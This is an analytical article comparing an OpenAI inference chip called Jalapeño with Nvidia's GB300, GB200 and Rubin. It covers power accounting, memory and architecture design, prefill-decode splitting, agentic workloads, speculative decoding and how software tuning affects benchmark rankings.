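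PUE measures the efficiency of the building, not the machines inside it. Hosts and switches count as computing equipment, so the 31 kilowatts that Jalapeño's hosts draw don't worsen a site's PUE. An operator could have an excellent PUE and still use much of its power for equipment other than accelerators.

All-in utility power includes both rack and data-center overhead. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives 2.12 kilowatts per GPU, about 50% more than the 1,400-watt rating. Lenovo's figure of 136 kilowatts for the system, divided by 72 GPUs and multiplied by a PUE of 1.12, gives the same result. For Jalapeño, the rack figures and a PUE of 1.1 give 1.38 to 1.55 kilowatts per chip.

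On this basis, Jalapeño's lead at peak throughput is 1.14 to 1.28 on DeepSeek and 1.05 to 1.18 on Kimi, close to the rack result. If both systems run in buildings with the same PUE, the ratio doesn't change, because the overhead multiplies both systems' power by the same number. SemiAnalysis's *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) makes a similar assumption when comparing Nvidia's own systems. It applies one PUE to all the liquid-cooled chips because most data centers have to accommodate many kinds of equipment. If Jalapeño needed a building with a PUE of 1.2 and the GB300 one with 1.1, the ratio would fall by 8 percent.

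### Why SemiAnalysis still finds a clear lead

Shan and colleagues' main chart also uses all-in utility power, and Jalapeño leads every other chip in it. Jalapeño runs without speculative decoding, while the other chips use their best configurations with it. Shan and colleagues write that Jalapeño beats Blackwell "across almost all scenarios", which appears to conflict with an estimate that puts the two chips almost level on Kimi.

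The estimate and the chart can both be right. The estimate compares peak throughput, while the chart compares throughput at the same interactivity (the speed each user gets), and Jalapeño's lead grows as that speed rises.

Using rack power instead of rated package power multiplies any of Jalapeño's leads over the GB300 by 0.65 to 0.77. That removes most of a 1.5-fold lead, but the nine-fold lead that Shan and colleagues reported on Kimi at 100 tokens per second per user would still be about six-fold when multiplied by 0.65.

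Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek can be checked against public GB300 results. SemiAnalysis lists the GB300 at 5,394 tokens per second per chip when each user gets 162 tokens per second. At 2.12 kilowatts of utility power per chip, that is about 2,540 tokens per second per kilowatt. Dividing Jalapeño's result at 169 tokens per second per user by its estimated all-in power gives 5,550 to 6,200 tokens per second per kilowatt. That would put Jalapeño ahead by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4, roughly twice the factor at peak throughput.

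This comparison assumes that SemiAnalysis and OpenAI used the same prompt and answer lengths. SemiAnalysis' GB300 result presumably includes speculative decoding, since it is more than 30 times what OpenAI reported for the GB300 at a similar speed without it. The ratio of 104 in OpenAI's appendix is therefore so high mostly because it leaves out speculative decoding, which an operator would use. Jalapeño would still lead by a factor of more than two after accounting for speculative decoding and the full power overhead.

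At 93 tokens per second per user, the GB300 produces 12,534 tokens per second per chip, or about 5,900 per utility kilowatt. Jalapeño produces about the same number per utility kilowatt while serving each user at 169 tokens per second. Its advantage per utility kilowatt is modest for a service that can accept slower answers and much larger for one that sells fast responses.

The tokens and chips counted can also change a comparison. Unlike OpenAI's comparisons, some of SemiAnalysis' count only output tokens, but this barely affects the ratios.

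Counting only some of the chips has a larger effect. Many Nvidia systems assign prefill to one group of GPUs and decode to another. Ibarra and colleagues note that InferenceX normally divides output tokens by the power of the decode GPUs alone. If half the GPUs did prefill, this would double the apparent output per watt. Jalapeño performs both phases on the same chips, so a fair comparison must count all the Nvidia GPUs. Ibarra and colleagues did so when they recalculated their data to match Nvidia's method.

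SemiAnalysis may not have applied its all-in power figures consistently to Jalapeño. On GPT-OSS, Shan and colleagues describe Jalapeño's throughput per megawatt as nearly double the GB200's best and more than 50 times the GB200's result with a single request. Those figures match OpenAI's ratios based on rated package power, 1.9 and 53.7. All-in power would give the same ratios only if overhead raised both chips' power by the same proportion.

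If Jalapeño had proportionally the same overhead as the GB300, each chip would need 1.06 kilowatts at the utility connection, or 136 kilowatts for all 128. That is less than the 161 kilowatts SemiAnalysis gives for the two racks before cooling. Either the GPT-OSS comparison uses rated power, or SemiAnalysis assumed less overhead for Jalapeño than its rack figures imply. Either way, the chart would overstate Jalapeño's lead at the utility connection, by about 30 to 46 percent if the GB200's overhead resembles the GB300's.

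### Provisioned power and actual draw

Operators have to build for the highest load their equipment could reach, because the utility connection, cooling and backup generators all have fixed limits, and exceeding one could shut down part of the site. They therefore reserve power for each rack before installing it, and the reserved amount determines how many racks fit. That is why SemiAnalysis' *Tokens per megawatt* uses provisioned utility power and describes chip TDP as less useful for planning a facility.

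Provisioned power is an estimate of what a system might need. In October 2025, Chen and colleagues calculated it by adding up the TDP of every component, and noted that average consumption would be lower. SemiAnalysis' *Thermal design power* describes a later project to extend the benchmark from rated figures toward measured draw. Measured draw is the right basis for estimating OpenAI's electricity use and bill, but it determines how many chips a site can hold only if the operator can guarantee that they will stay below a limit.

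Jalapeño's host rack is provisioned for about 50 kilowatts but draws 31, leaving 19 unused. Limiting each of the 128 chips to 550 watts could free another 19 kilowatts, if the provisioned figure assumes 700 watts per chip. A site could then fit 12 to 14 percent more of these systems. OpenAI's tests suggest that the chips could run the three public models within that limit, though a heavier workload might need the full 700 watts.

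Nvidia sells ways to narrow the same gap. The GB300's power shelves store energy and release it during short peaks, which steadies the load on the grid. In tests on the same workload, they cut peak grid demand by 30 percent compared with the GB200 while delivering similar power to the GPUs, according to Futurum Group's *Is NVIDIA’s GB300 NVL72 Power Shelf the Answer to AI’s Grid Strain?*. Technology Magazine's *Nvidia GB300 NVL72 Ensures Consistent Data Centre AI Power* says operators can use the smoother load to fit more racks within an existing power budget.

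NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims that its power-management software can let a site run up to 40 percent more GPUs on the same number of megawatts. If a GB300 site achieved the full 40 percent without losing speed, its provisioned power per GPU would fall from 2.12 to 1.51 kilowatts. At peak throughput on DeepSeek, the GB300 would then do 10 to 22 percent more work per provisioned kilowatt than a Jalapeño system without power-management software.

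That is a vendor's best case, and GPUs that share a tight power budget may have to slow down when many are busy at once. OpenAI could also manage Jalapeño's power more tightly. But at peak throughput the two systems are close enough that power management could determine which one does more work at a given site.

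## Finding out why the chip does more per watt

How long Jalapeño's lead lasts, and which kinds of work it applies to, depends on how much of it comes from the architecture rather than from newer memory and manufacturing. The specifications give a first indication of that split.

### What the specifications predict

ServeTheHome lists Jalapeño's main figures from OpenAI's Hot Chips slides, and NVIDIA publishes equivalent figures for its own chips. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) adds Jalapeño's 8-bit speed. One PFLOP/s is a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second, and chips do more operations per second when they store each number in fewer bits.

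| Per package | Jalapeño | GB300 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power | 700 W | 1,400 W | 1,200 W |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 13.4 PFLOP/s | 15 PFLOP/s | 10 PFLOP/s |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 3.4 PFLOP/s | 5 PFLOP/s | 5 PFLOP/s |
| Memory | 216 GiB of HBM4 | 288 GB of HBM3E | 192 GB of HBM3E |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| 4-bit arithmetic per watt (calculated) | 19.1 TFLOP/s | 10.7 TFLOP/s | 8.3 TFLOP/s |
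| Bandwidth per watt (calculated) | 22.0 GB/s | 5.7 GB/s | 6.7 GB/s |

Per rated watt, Jalapeño has 1.79 times the GB300's 4-bit arithmetic and 3.85 times its memory bandwidth.

Eight of every nine tokens in OpenAI's test belong to the prompt, and processing the prompt depends mostly on arithmetic. At peak throughput, Jalapeño's performance per watt should therefore be close to 1.79 times the GB300's. The measured ratios were 1.67 on DeepSeek R1 and 1.53 on Kimi K2.5, a little below that prediction and far below the bandwidth ratio. Against the GB200, the specifications predict a ratio of 2.30, and the measured ratio on GPT-OSS was 1.90.

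Precision may explain the shortfall. At 8 bits, Jalapeño has only 1.36 times the GB300's arithmetic per watt. On a model that runs partly at 4 bits and partly at 8, its lead would fall between 1.36 and 1.79 times, as it does in both results.

Shan and colleagues' figure of 13.4 PFLOP/s is for the revised B0 silicon, but OpenAI ran the tests on A0. If B0's 25 percent gain per watt over A0 came entirely from faster arithmetic, A0 could do only 1.43 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per watt as the GB300. In that case, Jalapeño made better use of its arithmetic capacity in the tests than the GB300 did.

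Even a close match wouldn't prove that arithmetic was the limit. DeepSeek R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its specialized subnetworks, called experts. It uses about 37 billion of its 670 billion parameters per token, which takes roughly 74 billion operations. At peak throughput, that comes to about 1.0 PFLOP/s for a Jalapeño package and 1.2 for a GB300, around 8 percent of each chip's 4-bit maximum. The estimate leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, but adding it would not bring either chip near its limit. Both chips must spend most of their time reading memory, exchanging data or waiting. Jalapeño can do more arithmetic per watt, and it uses about the same small share of that capacity as the GB300.

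### Why memory bandwidth doesn't explain the fast responses

In the low-latency results, Jalapeño led in time between tokens by a factor of 4.1 on DeepSeek and 3.8 on Kimi. These factors are close to the 3.85 ratio of bandwidth per watt only by coincidence, because time between tokens depends on the total bandwidth of the chips that share a request, not on their power ratings. One Jalapeño has only 1.93 times the bandwidth of one GB300, so with equal numbers of chips, a further factor of about two would remain unexplained.

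Reading the weights also takes very little of the time needed to produce a token. DeepSeek's 37 billion active parameters occupy about 19 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The nine or so GB300s that serve a single user at top speed could read them in about 0.26 milliseconds, but they take 5.90 milliseconds to produce a token. Doubling their memory bandwidth would save only 0.13 milliseconds. Jalapeño takes 1.43 milliseconds per token, including about 0.15 milliseconds to read the weights if eight chips share the work and less if 32 do.

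DeepSeek has 61 layers that must run one after another. The GB300 takes about 97 microseconds per layer on average, and Jalapeño takes about 23. Most of the improvement must come from shorter delays within each layer, though OpenAI may also have used more chips per request.

OpenAI acknowledged at Hot Chips that bandwidth is not the only limit. According to its slides, 128 Jalapeños have a combined bandwidth of more than one petabyte per second. Tom's Hardware calculates that a model with a trillion 4-bit parameters takes up about half a terabyte, so the chips could read all of it more than 2,000 times a second. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI used bandwidth to estimate a maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second per user, or 5,000 to 10,000 with speculative decoding, but said the real system falls well below both ranges.

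The best result on Kimi, a model of that size, was 694 tokens per second. The real gap is wider than this suggests, because the ceiling assumes that the chips read every parameter for each token, and a mixture-of-experts model needs only some of them. GPUs fall further short of the ceiling. In *重新设计推理芯片* ("Redesigning the inference chip"), the engineer zartbot estimates that most serving software on Nvidia's B300 generation reaches 100 to 200 tokens per second per user, about a tenth of the ceiling.

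### How much comes from newer memory and manufacturing

TSMC makes Jalapeño's compute die on its N3P process and the GB300's two dies on the older 4NP. Jalapeño also has HBM4 memory, while the GB300 uses HBM3E.

The effect of the memory is fairly easy to separate from other causes of the gain. Tom's Hardware reported in June that the Jalapeño package appears to hold one compute die and six stacks of memory. If so, each stack delivers 2.57 terabytes per second, compared with 1.0 for each of the GB300's eight stacks.

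Shan and colleagues infer that each data pin on Jalapeño's memory carries 10 gigabits per second, about 28 percent more than a pin on the GB300's memory. At that speed, a total of 15.4 terabytes per second requires about 2,050 pins per stack, twice the GB300's 1,024. Together, the extra pins and higher speed account for the 2.57-fold increase in bandwidth per stack. Any chipmaker that can buy HBM4 gets most of that improvement.

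The rest of the bandwidth lead comes from how much memory OpenAI chose to put beside each compute die. Jalapeño has one memory stack for every 117 watts of rated power, while the GB300 has one for every 175. Jalapeño therefore has 1.5 times as many stacks per watt. Multiplying this by its 2.57-fold lead in bandwidth per stack gives the full 3.85-fold lead in bandwidth per watt.

The effects of process and design are harder to separate for arithmetic. The best available comparison is Nvidia's Rubin, which Shan and colleagues say uses the same process. By their figures, Rubin delivers 15.2 to 19.4 TFLOP/s per watt, depending on its power setting, compared with 19.1 for Jalapeño. Jalapeño leads the GB300 by 79 percent, but its lead over Rubin is between nothing and 26 percent. Nvidia achieved most of the same improvement in one generation, although some of that also came from design changes.

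Jalapeño keeps more of its bandwidth lead against Rubin. zartbot puts Rubin's bandwidth at 22 terabytes per second, which would leave Jalapeño with about twice Rubin's bandwidth per watt.

Engineering can still matter when the manufacturing process stays the same, as B0's expected 25 percent gain over A0 shows. OpenAI also used AI to improve the circuits. Shan and colleagues report that this made the matrix units 10 percent smaller and the vector units 8 percent smaller, which leaves room for more arithmetic circuits on a die of the same size.

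### How the design reduces waiting

A GPU copes with slow memory by keeping thousands of threads (small streams of instructions) ready to run and switching to another when one has to wait for data. Zartbot explains that this works well with large batches, but small ones don't supply enough threads to fill the gaps. The chip may then use neither its arithmetic units nor its memory bandwidth fully, because its parts are waiting for one another. Zartbot calls this third condition a stall, and the roofline model doesn't account for it.

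GPUs also let every core reach every part of memory through a large shared cache. This makes them easier to program, but data now has to travel farther across the chip. zartbot says Nvidia has split the cache into partitions since its Ampere generation, and that crossing between them adds about 200 clock cycles on Hopper and nearly 400 on Blackwell. Requests that arrive together also have to queue.

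Jalapeño has no such shared cache. Tom's Hardware reports that the chip has 64 core slices, each paired with its own portion of HBM. Dividing the package totals by 64 gives each slice about 0.21 PFLOP/s of arithmetic, 3.4 GiB of memory and 240 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. Each slice reads its own memory over a short path, so software has to place weights and KV caches in the memory of the slices that will use them.

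During decode, for example, software has already spread the matrix over the slices before a matrix multiplication starts. Each slice receives the input it needs and multiplies it by its own part of the matrix to produce a partial result. The slices then combine their results and start the next step. Almost all the data stays in place because the weights are far larger than the results that have to move.

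Combining the results is a collective operation, in which many cores take part in a single exchange. On a GPU, cores run independently, so the chip has to check that all of them have finished before it continues. Jalapeño has a dedicated network for common collective operations and a separate general network for everything else. Shan and colleagues write that software can overlap much of the communication with computation if it places the data carefully.

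The matrix engine in each slice is a weight-stationary systolic array, a design that Google's TPU chips also use. It is a grid of small multipliers, each loaded with one weight. As inputs pass through the grid, each multiplier adds its product to a running total and passes the total to the next one. Leaving the weights in place saves power because less data has to move, according to TechInsights, which bases its description on OpenAI's patents.

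Large arrays waste capacity when a matrix doesn't fit them. In an illustrative case, a matrix 300 columns wide needs two passes through an array 256 columns wide, which leaves 41 percent of the array's column capacity idle over the two passes. An array 64 columns wide needs five passes but leaves only 6 percent idle. Shan and colleagues say that Jalapeño supports smaller matrix shapes than the TPU and so avoids sudden drops in performance.

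Jalapeño's cores also fetch data differently. Most AI accelerators have a small local memory that software manages directly. The program starts a copy from main memory, waits for confirmation and then begins calculating. That wait is about the same length however little work follows, so it takes up a larger share of the time when batches are small. Jalapeño's cores have ordinary caches and can execute instructions out of order, running whichever are ready. They also request data before it is needed (prefetching), and if the request is well timed, the core doesn't have to wait.

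The chip also switches off blocks that a phase doesn't need. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI prefers this to a separate chip for each phase, because an idle accelerator still needs power for its memory and network connections. Switching off idle blocks may help explain why the chip drew no more than 550 watts in the tests, though the tests don't show how much power this saved.

Large models need many chips, so OpenAI applied similar reasoning to the network between them. Each chip can send 600 gigabytes per second to the other 127 in its rack and another 200 to a wider group of 2,048. The faster local network suits tensor parallelism, which splits each matrix over several chips that must exchange data at every layer. The slower network suits expert parallelism, which places different experts on different chips. The GB300's connection is faster, at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction,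 but it links only 72 chips in an NVL72 system.

Communication also uses energy, but the network probably contributes more to Jalapeño's speed than to its power savings. Converge Digest reports that OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, expects current optical links to reach a limit of about 5 picojoules per bit and wants future links to use less than 2. Sending 200 gigabytes per second takes 8 watts at 5 picojoules per bit and about 3 watts at 2, both small next to a 700-watt rating.

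### Why prefill and decode share the same chips

Many Nvidia systems run the two phases on separate groups of GPUs, which is called prefill-decode disaggregation. Each group can use the batch sizes and settings that suit its phase, and long prompts don't delay other users' next tokens. Shan and colleagues were surprised that OpenAI chose not to do this, since it considerably improves the performance of Nvidia and AMD GPUs even when both groups contain identical chips.

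OpenAI's main reason is that the balance between the phases keeps changing. Reading a long document requires a lot of prefill, while writing a long answer requires a lot of decode. An operator that fixes the size of each group can process requests only as fast as the more overloaded group allows:

output = min(prefill capacity ÷ prefill work, decode capacity ÷ decode work)

In this hypothetical example, an operator splits 100 chips into 60 for prefill and 40 for decode. The split makes each chip 30 percent more productive, but the operator can't move chips between the groups.

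| Prefill's share of the work | Overloaded group | Output compared with 100 shared chips (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Prefill | 98% |
| 60% | Neither | 130% |
| 50% | Decode | 104% |
| 40% | Decode | 87% |
| 30% | Decode | 74% |

Splitting prefill and decode between two groups of chips works better as long as prefill makes up between 48 and 78 percent of the work. If prefill's share falls to 40 percent, more than half of the prefill chips sit idle while requests queue for decode. An operator can recover part of the loss by reassigning some of the chips, but only if both groups use the same kind of chip.

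NVIDIA has specialized further with LPX, separate hardware for interactive generation. A tray of eight LPX chips has 4 gigabytes of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 1.2 petabytes per second. Eight Jalapeños have about a tenth of that bandwidth but more than 400 times as much memory. LPX should be very fast for the work it suits, but the operator has to predict how much of that work there will be.

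Splitting the phases also means moving the KV cache from the prefill chip to the decode chip. OpenAI emphasizes this overhead, but the transfer takes little time or energy for a request like the one in its tests. Sending a 1-gigabyte cache at 200 gigabytes per second would take 5 milliseconds, compared with at least 1.65 seconds for a whole request on DeepSeek. At 5 picojoules per bit, the transfer would use 0.04 joules, while the whole request uses about 460 joules.

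Real systems can lose much more time than this to software and queues. zartbot describes a commercial service that split prefill from decode and cut the time to the first token by 40 percent just by changing the protocol that transferred the cache. Longer prompts increase the delay because they produce larger caches.

Speculative decoding is another reason for OpenAI to keep the work on the same group of chips. The draft model and the large model constantly exchange tokens, so running them on separate groups could use up the time that drafting saves.

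Shan and colleagues conclude that splitting the phases can still work better where demand is large, stable and predictable, especially on GPUs that need big batches to work efficiently. InferenceX's test is an ideal case for splitting, because the nominal lengths of the prompt and answer never change. Jalapeño led at peak throughput without splitting the phases, and its flexibility should help more in a service where the mix of prompt and answer lengths varies.

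### What the design gives up

OpenAI can't use the gain for training. Most of Jalapeño's arithmetic advantage is at 4-bit precision, which Tom's Hardware notes may not be enough for training. Unlike a GPU, Jalapeño can't switch to training when fewer customers are using it.

The chip is also harder to program well. Engineers write a program called a kernel for each main operation in a model, such as attention. On Jalapeño, a kernel has to specify where data sits and when each core should fetch it. Shan and colleagues say some kernels run to about 3,000 lines of hand-tuned code. Prefetching makes this harder because its timing is less predictable than the timing of copies software starts directly.

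OpenAI relies on its coding agent, Codex, for much of this work. With Codex and its GPT-Astra model, the team got the three test models running at high performance within two months, although none had been in the original production plan. Before the DeepSeek test, OpenAI had no kernels for the kind of attention DeepSeek uses. Shan and colleagues say Codex wrote the needed kernels without help from the company's kernel engineers.

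For selected parts of GPT-OSS, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by human experts. OpenAI notes that these figures don't apply to the whole model. If those parts took up half of the running time, for example, the model would run only 1.20 to 1.29 times faster overall.

Software therefore accounts for some of the measured gain, though nobody has published how much. Shan and colleagues saw throughput double at some speeds in under two weeks without new hardware, which was a larger gain than any of Jalapeño's leads per watt at peak throughput. OpenAI also combines a model's whole decode loop into one large kernel, which avoids the delay of starting each operation from the host processor. Engineers can write such kernels for GPUs too, so a rival could copy that part of the gain.

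Shan and colleagues consider the software proven, while TechInsights calls its maturity a weak point. Performance that can double in two weeks suggests that the software was still immature in August and could improve further.

OpenAI says that every new model family still needs its own kernels and optimizations. That work is reasonable for a company that serves a few models to very many users, since it can be spread over trillions of tokens. The gain would be harder to achieve on a model with little traffic, or on one that OpenAI replaces before the tuning is finished.

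## Checking the test workload and the choice of rival chip

OpenAI measured Jalapeño on one kind of request, a prompt of about 8,000 tokens followed by an answer of about 1,000, with no conversation before or after it. But Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in *AgentX* that long sessions with AI agents now dominate inference traffic, and that agentic spending by OpenAI's enterprise customers overtook spending on ChatGPT in April 2026.

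### What agent sessions add

AgentX is the newer workload in InferenceX. SemiAnalysis built it from 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A client program replays the sessions with their original timing, including the pauses while the agent runs a tool, and then repeats the test with more sessions at once. The text is anonymized but repeats passages in the same pattern as the originals.

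In such a session, the model might ask to open a file, read the contents, propose a change and read the error messages from a test. At each step, the model receives the whole history plus a little new text, so prompts grow much faster than answers. Quilici and colleagues recorded these lengths on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a recent open model.

| | OpenAI's test | AgentX on DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Median prompt | About 8,000 tokens | 88,000 tokens |
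| Longest 1 percent of prompts | About 8,000 tokens | More than 675,000 tokens |
| Median answer | About 1,000 tokens | 413 tokens |
| Longest 10 percent of answers | About 1,000 tokens | More than 2,200 tokens |
| Turns in a session | 1 | Tens or hundreds |

The chip has already calculated the KV cache for the earlier part of the conversation, and a system that has kept this cache can reuse it instead of processing all 88,000 tokens at every step. If the cache covers 95 percent of the prompt, about 4,400 prompt tokens are new, or 11 for each token of a median answer. That is not far from the ratio of 8 in OpenAI's test.

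The difference is in what the chip must store and read. During decode, it must read the cache of an 88,000-token history, about ten times as long as the history in OpenAI's test, although some models read only part of the cache. If the system has discarded the cache, it must process all 88,000 tokens again, which is 20 times as much prefill.

Memory capacity therefore matters much more than in the 8,000-token test. Quilici and colleagues compared two Nvidia servers with eight GPUs each, running DeepSeek V4 Pro. The B300 has 50 percent more memory than the B200, but its server could hold caches for nearly twice as many tokens (43 million against 22 million), because the model's weights take up the same space on both. With 384 sessions at once, the B300 server had 91 percent of the tokens it needed in its fast memory. With 196 sessions, the B200 server had only 73 percent there and fetched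 nearly 20 percent from the host computer's slower memory.

A tray of eight Jalapeños has about 1,855 gigabytes of fast memory, between the roughly 1,536 of a B200 server and the 2,304 of a B300 server. Interpolating between the two servers' results gives an estimate of about 31 million cached tokens for the tray. Eight GB300s have as much memory as the B300 server but twice the rated power of the Jalapeño tray, so Jalapeño could hold about 40 percent more cached tokens per rated watt. This assumes that Jalapeño stores the cache as compactly as the Nvidia chips do.

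Jalapeño has less host memory to use when its fast memory is full. Shan and colleagues list 1.5 terabytes in each Jalapeño host, while the B300 server in the AgentX test had 3 terabytes. Quilici and colleagues say host memory works best as a second tier when it is 1.5 to 3 times as large as the space for caches in fast memory. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on one Jalapeño tray, it would be about 1.4 times as large.

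Routing can also cause problems. A large service has many separate caches, and it should send each new step of a session to the chips that hold that session's history. In one test of the model MiniMax M3 on GB200s, four groups of chips each kept a private quarter of the cache. The system could have reused 96 percent of prompt tokens but reused only 28.8 percent, because it kept sending sessions to the wrong group. It therefore processed 71.2 percent of the tokens instead of 4 percent, about 18 times as many. The chips were working normally, and a faster chip would have repeated the same work.

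SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* lists other overhead that a single request of 8,000 tokens doesn't reveal, including moving caches between kinds of memory and converting a growing conversation into tokens at every turn. On one AgentX trace, engineers cut the average time for that conversion from 185 milliseconds to 11. A delay of 185 milliseconds would be more than a tenth of the 1.65 seconds Jalapeño needed for a complete request on DeepSeek R1.

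### Why rankings change

AMD's MI355X ran Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on short single requests the day the model came out. But Quilici and colleagues found the standard open-source version unusable for long agent sessions for the first week. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* traces another AMD weakness to a missing software function for copying many pieces of cache at once. A test with fixed-length requests would never have called that function.

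The ranking of Nvidia's own products also varies. On MiniMax M3, servers with eight B200s or B300s did more work per dollar than the large GB200 and GB300 racks, partly because the request-routing software became a bottleneck in the racks.

One chip's lead over another can be larger or smaller on agent sessions than on a fixed-length test. NVIDIA puts the GB300's throughput per megawatt at up to 40 times that of the older H200 on the fixed-length test of DeepSeek R1, with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. On AgentX, the figure is up to 15 times for DeepSeek V4 Pro and about 80 times for Kimi K3. Both the model and the workload differ between the tests, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributes. But the fixed-length ratio is a poor guide to the ratio on agent sessions, even for two chips from the same company.

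As of August, Shan and colleagues had seen no AgentX results for Jalapeño, and none appear to have come out since. OpenAI's engineers have demonstrated Codex, the company's coding agent, running on the chip at 1.2 milliseconds per token, or over 800 tokens a second. The chip can therefore run an agent quickly for one user, but serving thousands of sessions whose caches compete for space is harder.

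Jalapeño's capacity and bandwidth per watt should help with it. However, its serving software is new, while the engines that run on Nvidia's chips received dozens of fixes in the months before AgentX's release because their developers were using the benchmark to find faults. OpenAI knows its own traffic and can tune for it directly, but the published tests don't show how far it has got.

### The age of the models

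By August, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B were no longer among the most capable open models. Nvidia and AMD had already published AgentX results for Kimi K3 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro. Shan and colleagues point out that larger and newer models are harder to get working on a new chip.

Kimi K3's size alone would be a challenge for Jalapeño. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that the model's weights take up nearly 1,500 gigabytes at about 4 bits per weight. They would fill 80 percent of the memory in a tray of eight Jalapeños and leave little room for caches, so OpenAI would have to spread the model over several trays and rely more on the network between them.

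Testing on an old model doesn't necessarily favor Jalapeño, though. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* notes that Nvidia's Hopper generation served DeepSeek R1 well for years because engineers kept improving the software for that model, while nobody has done the same for Kimi K3 on Hopper. OpenAI's DeepSeek R1 comparison was against some of Nvidia's best-tuned software. Both sides would have more tuning left to do on a new model, and the result would depend heavily on who did it sooner.

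### Speculative decoding

Published accounts disagree about whether Nvidia's chips used speculative decoding in the headline comparison. The appendix to OpenAI's post labels all three comparisons "STP" (single-token prediction), which would mean neither side used it. ServeTheHome, which covered the Hot Chips talk live, wrote that Jalapeño used single-token prediction but the Nvidia baselines used multi-token prediction.

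OpenAI's label is almost certainly right for the headline figures. ServeTheHome also describes a separate pair of slides that compares Jalapeño with a GB300 in multi-token mode on DeepSeek R1, and reports a narrower margin there. OpenAI would not have needed those slides if the main comparison had already used that mode. The speeds also support the label. In OpenAI's main comparison, the GB300 reaches at most 169 tokens per second per user on DeepSeek R1, while Ibarra and colleagues show it reaching 300 on the same model with speculative decoding. ServeTheHome's sentence fits the extra slides, and also the main chart in Shan and colleagues' article, where every rival had the feature turned on.

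The extra slides give the only published Jalapeño ratios from OpenAI with the feature on for the rival.

| DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño without speculative decoding | GB300 without it | GB300 with it |
|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño's lead in peak throughput per rated kilowatt | 1.67 | About 1.5 |
| Jalapeño's lead in time for a complete request | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Speculative decoding raised the GB300's peak throughput by about 11 percent and cut the time for its fastest request from 5.99 seconds to about 3.6. The gain at the peak is small because the feature doesn't speed up prefill, and because a chip serving a large batch has less idle capacity than one serving a single user to check draft tokens that it may then reject.

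Most operators would turn on speculative decoding, so 1.5 is the more realistic figure for the lead of today's Jalapeño over the GB300 on DeepSeek. The same adjustment lowers the whole-rack estimates. With the GB300 drawing 136 to 140 kilowatts per rack, Jalapeño's lead at peak throughput falls from between 1.15 and 1.25 to between 1.03 and 1.12. OpenAI has published no equivalent figures for Kimi K2.5 or GPT-OSS.

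Jalapeño should benefit from multi-token prediction as well. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI expects it to improve latency by a further 3 to 5 times at the same efficiency, but OpenAI has not published a measurement of this improvement.

A simple model shows what the forecast requires. Suppose a small draft model proposes seven tokens, each taking 5 percent as long as one pass of the large model, and the large model then checks them in a single pass. The whole cycle takes 1.35 times as long as an ordinary pass. If each draft token has a probability p of being accepted, given that the ones before it were, the average number of tokens per cycle is

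(1 − p⁸) ÷ (1 − p)

and dividing this by 1.35 gives the speedup. A speedup of 3 needs about four tokens per cycle, which takes an acceptance rate of 79 percent. A speedup of 5 needs almost seven of the eight possible tokens, and a rate of 95 percent. The lower end looks reachable on predictable text such as code. The upper end would need either a very good draft model or cheaper drafting than in this example.

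A user would see a smaller improvement than that, because prefill would take as long as before. If everything except decode takes 0.22 seconds of Jalapeño's 1.65-second request on DeepSeek, decoding 3 to 5 times faster would make the whole request 2.4 to 3.3 times faster. The forecast also can't be multiplied by the lead in peak throughput. If Jalapeño gained as little at its peak as the GB300 did, turning on the feature for both chips would bring the lead back to about 1.7.

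### First silicon and moving software

OpenAI tested the first silicon, A0, and Shan and colleagues estimate that the revised B0 version performs roughly 25 percent better per watt. If the whole gain carried over to the tested models, Jalapeño's performance per watt at peak throughput would rise from 1.53 to 1.91 times the GB300's on Kimi and from 1.67 to 2.08 times on DeepSeek. With speculative decoding on for the GB300, the B0 figure for DeepSeek would be about 1.9. No one has published a B0 benchmark, but Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI has a simulator that comes within 5 percent of measured hardware, so OpenAI should be able to predict the gain fairly well. OpenAI ran the A0 tests after only three months of work with actual chips and said in August that it was still improving the software.

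Nvidia's existing chips are also improving. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that software alone made them up to 1.6 times faster than in the previous round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. A gain of that size on DeepSeek R1 would cut a lead from 1.67 to 1.04, or a B0 lead from 2.08 to 1.3. But the 1.6 figure is a best case and may have come from a different model. DeepSeek R1 has been tuned for years, so further tuning would probably gain less on it than on newer models.

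A popular serving program was copying each prompt to the decode chips without using it. Removing that step raised the GB300's decode throughput by 12.7 percent on AgentX. Software changes like this can reverse a close result within days. Nvidia's B200 was level with AMD's MI355X on part of the DeepSeek V4 Pro test until 21 August 2026, when new software put it ahead. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* calls this a "flip". At peak throughput, Jalapeño's lead over the GB300 is small enough that software matters about as much as the chip.

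### Vera Rubin as the rival

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera processors. Like Jalapeño, Rubin uses HBM4 memory and TSMC's N3P process. TNW reported that OpenAI acknowledged it had not tested against Rubin, which had just started shipping. Shan and colleagues call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair" for this reason. Nvidia finished designing Rubin's complete package in October 2025, a month before OpenAI finished designing Jalapeño's.

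OpenAI had a practical reason to compare Jalapeño with the GB300, a Blackwell chip, because Blackwell had many public results and Rubin had almost none. But most Jalapeños will enter service in 2027, when an operator ordering from Nvidia would be ordering Rubin. The comparison with Rubin therefore matters more for deciding what to buy next, while the lead over the GB300 helps show what Jalapeño adds alongside the chips OpenAI already has.

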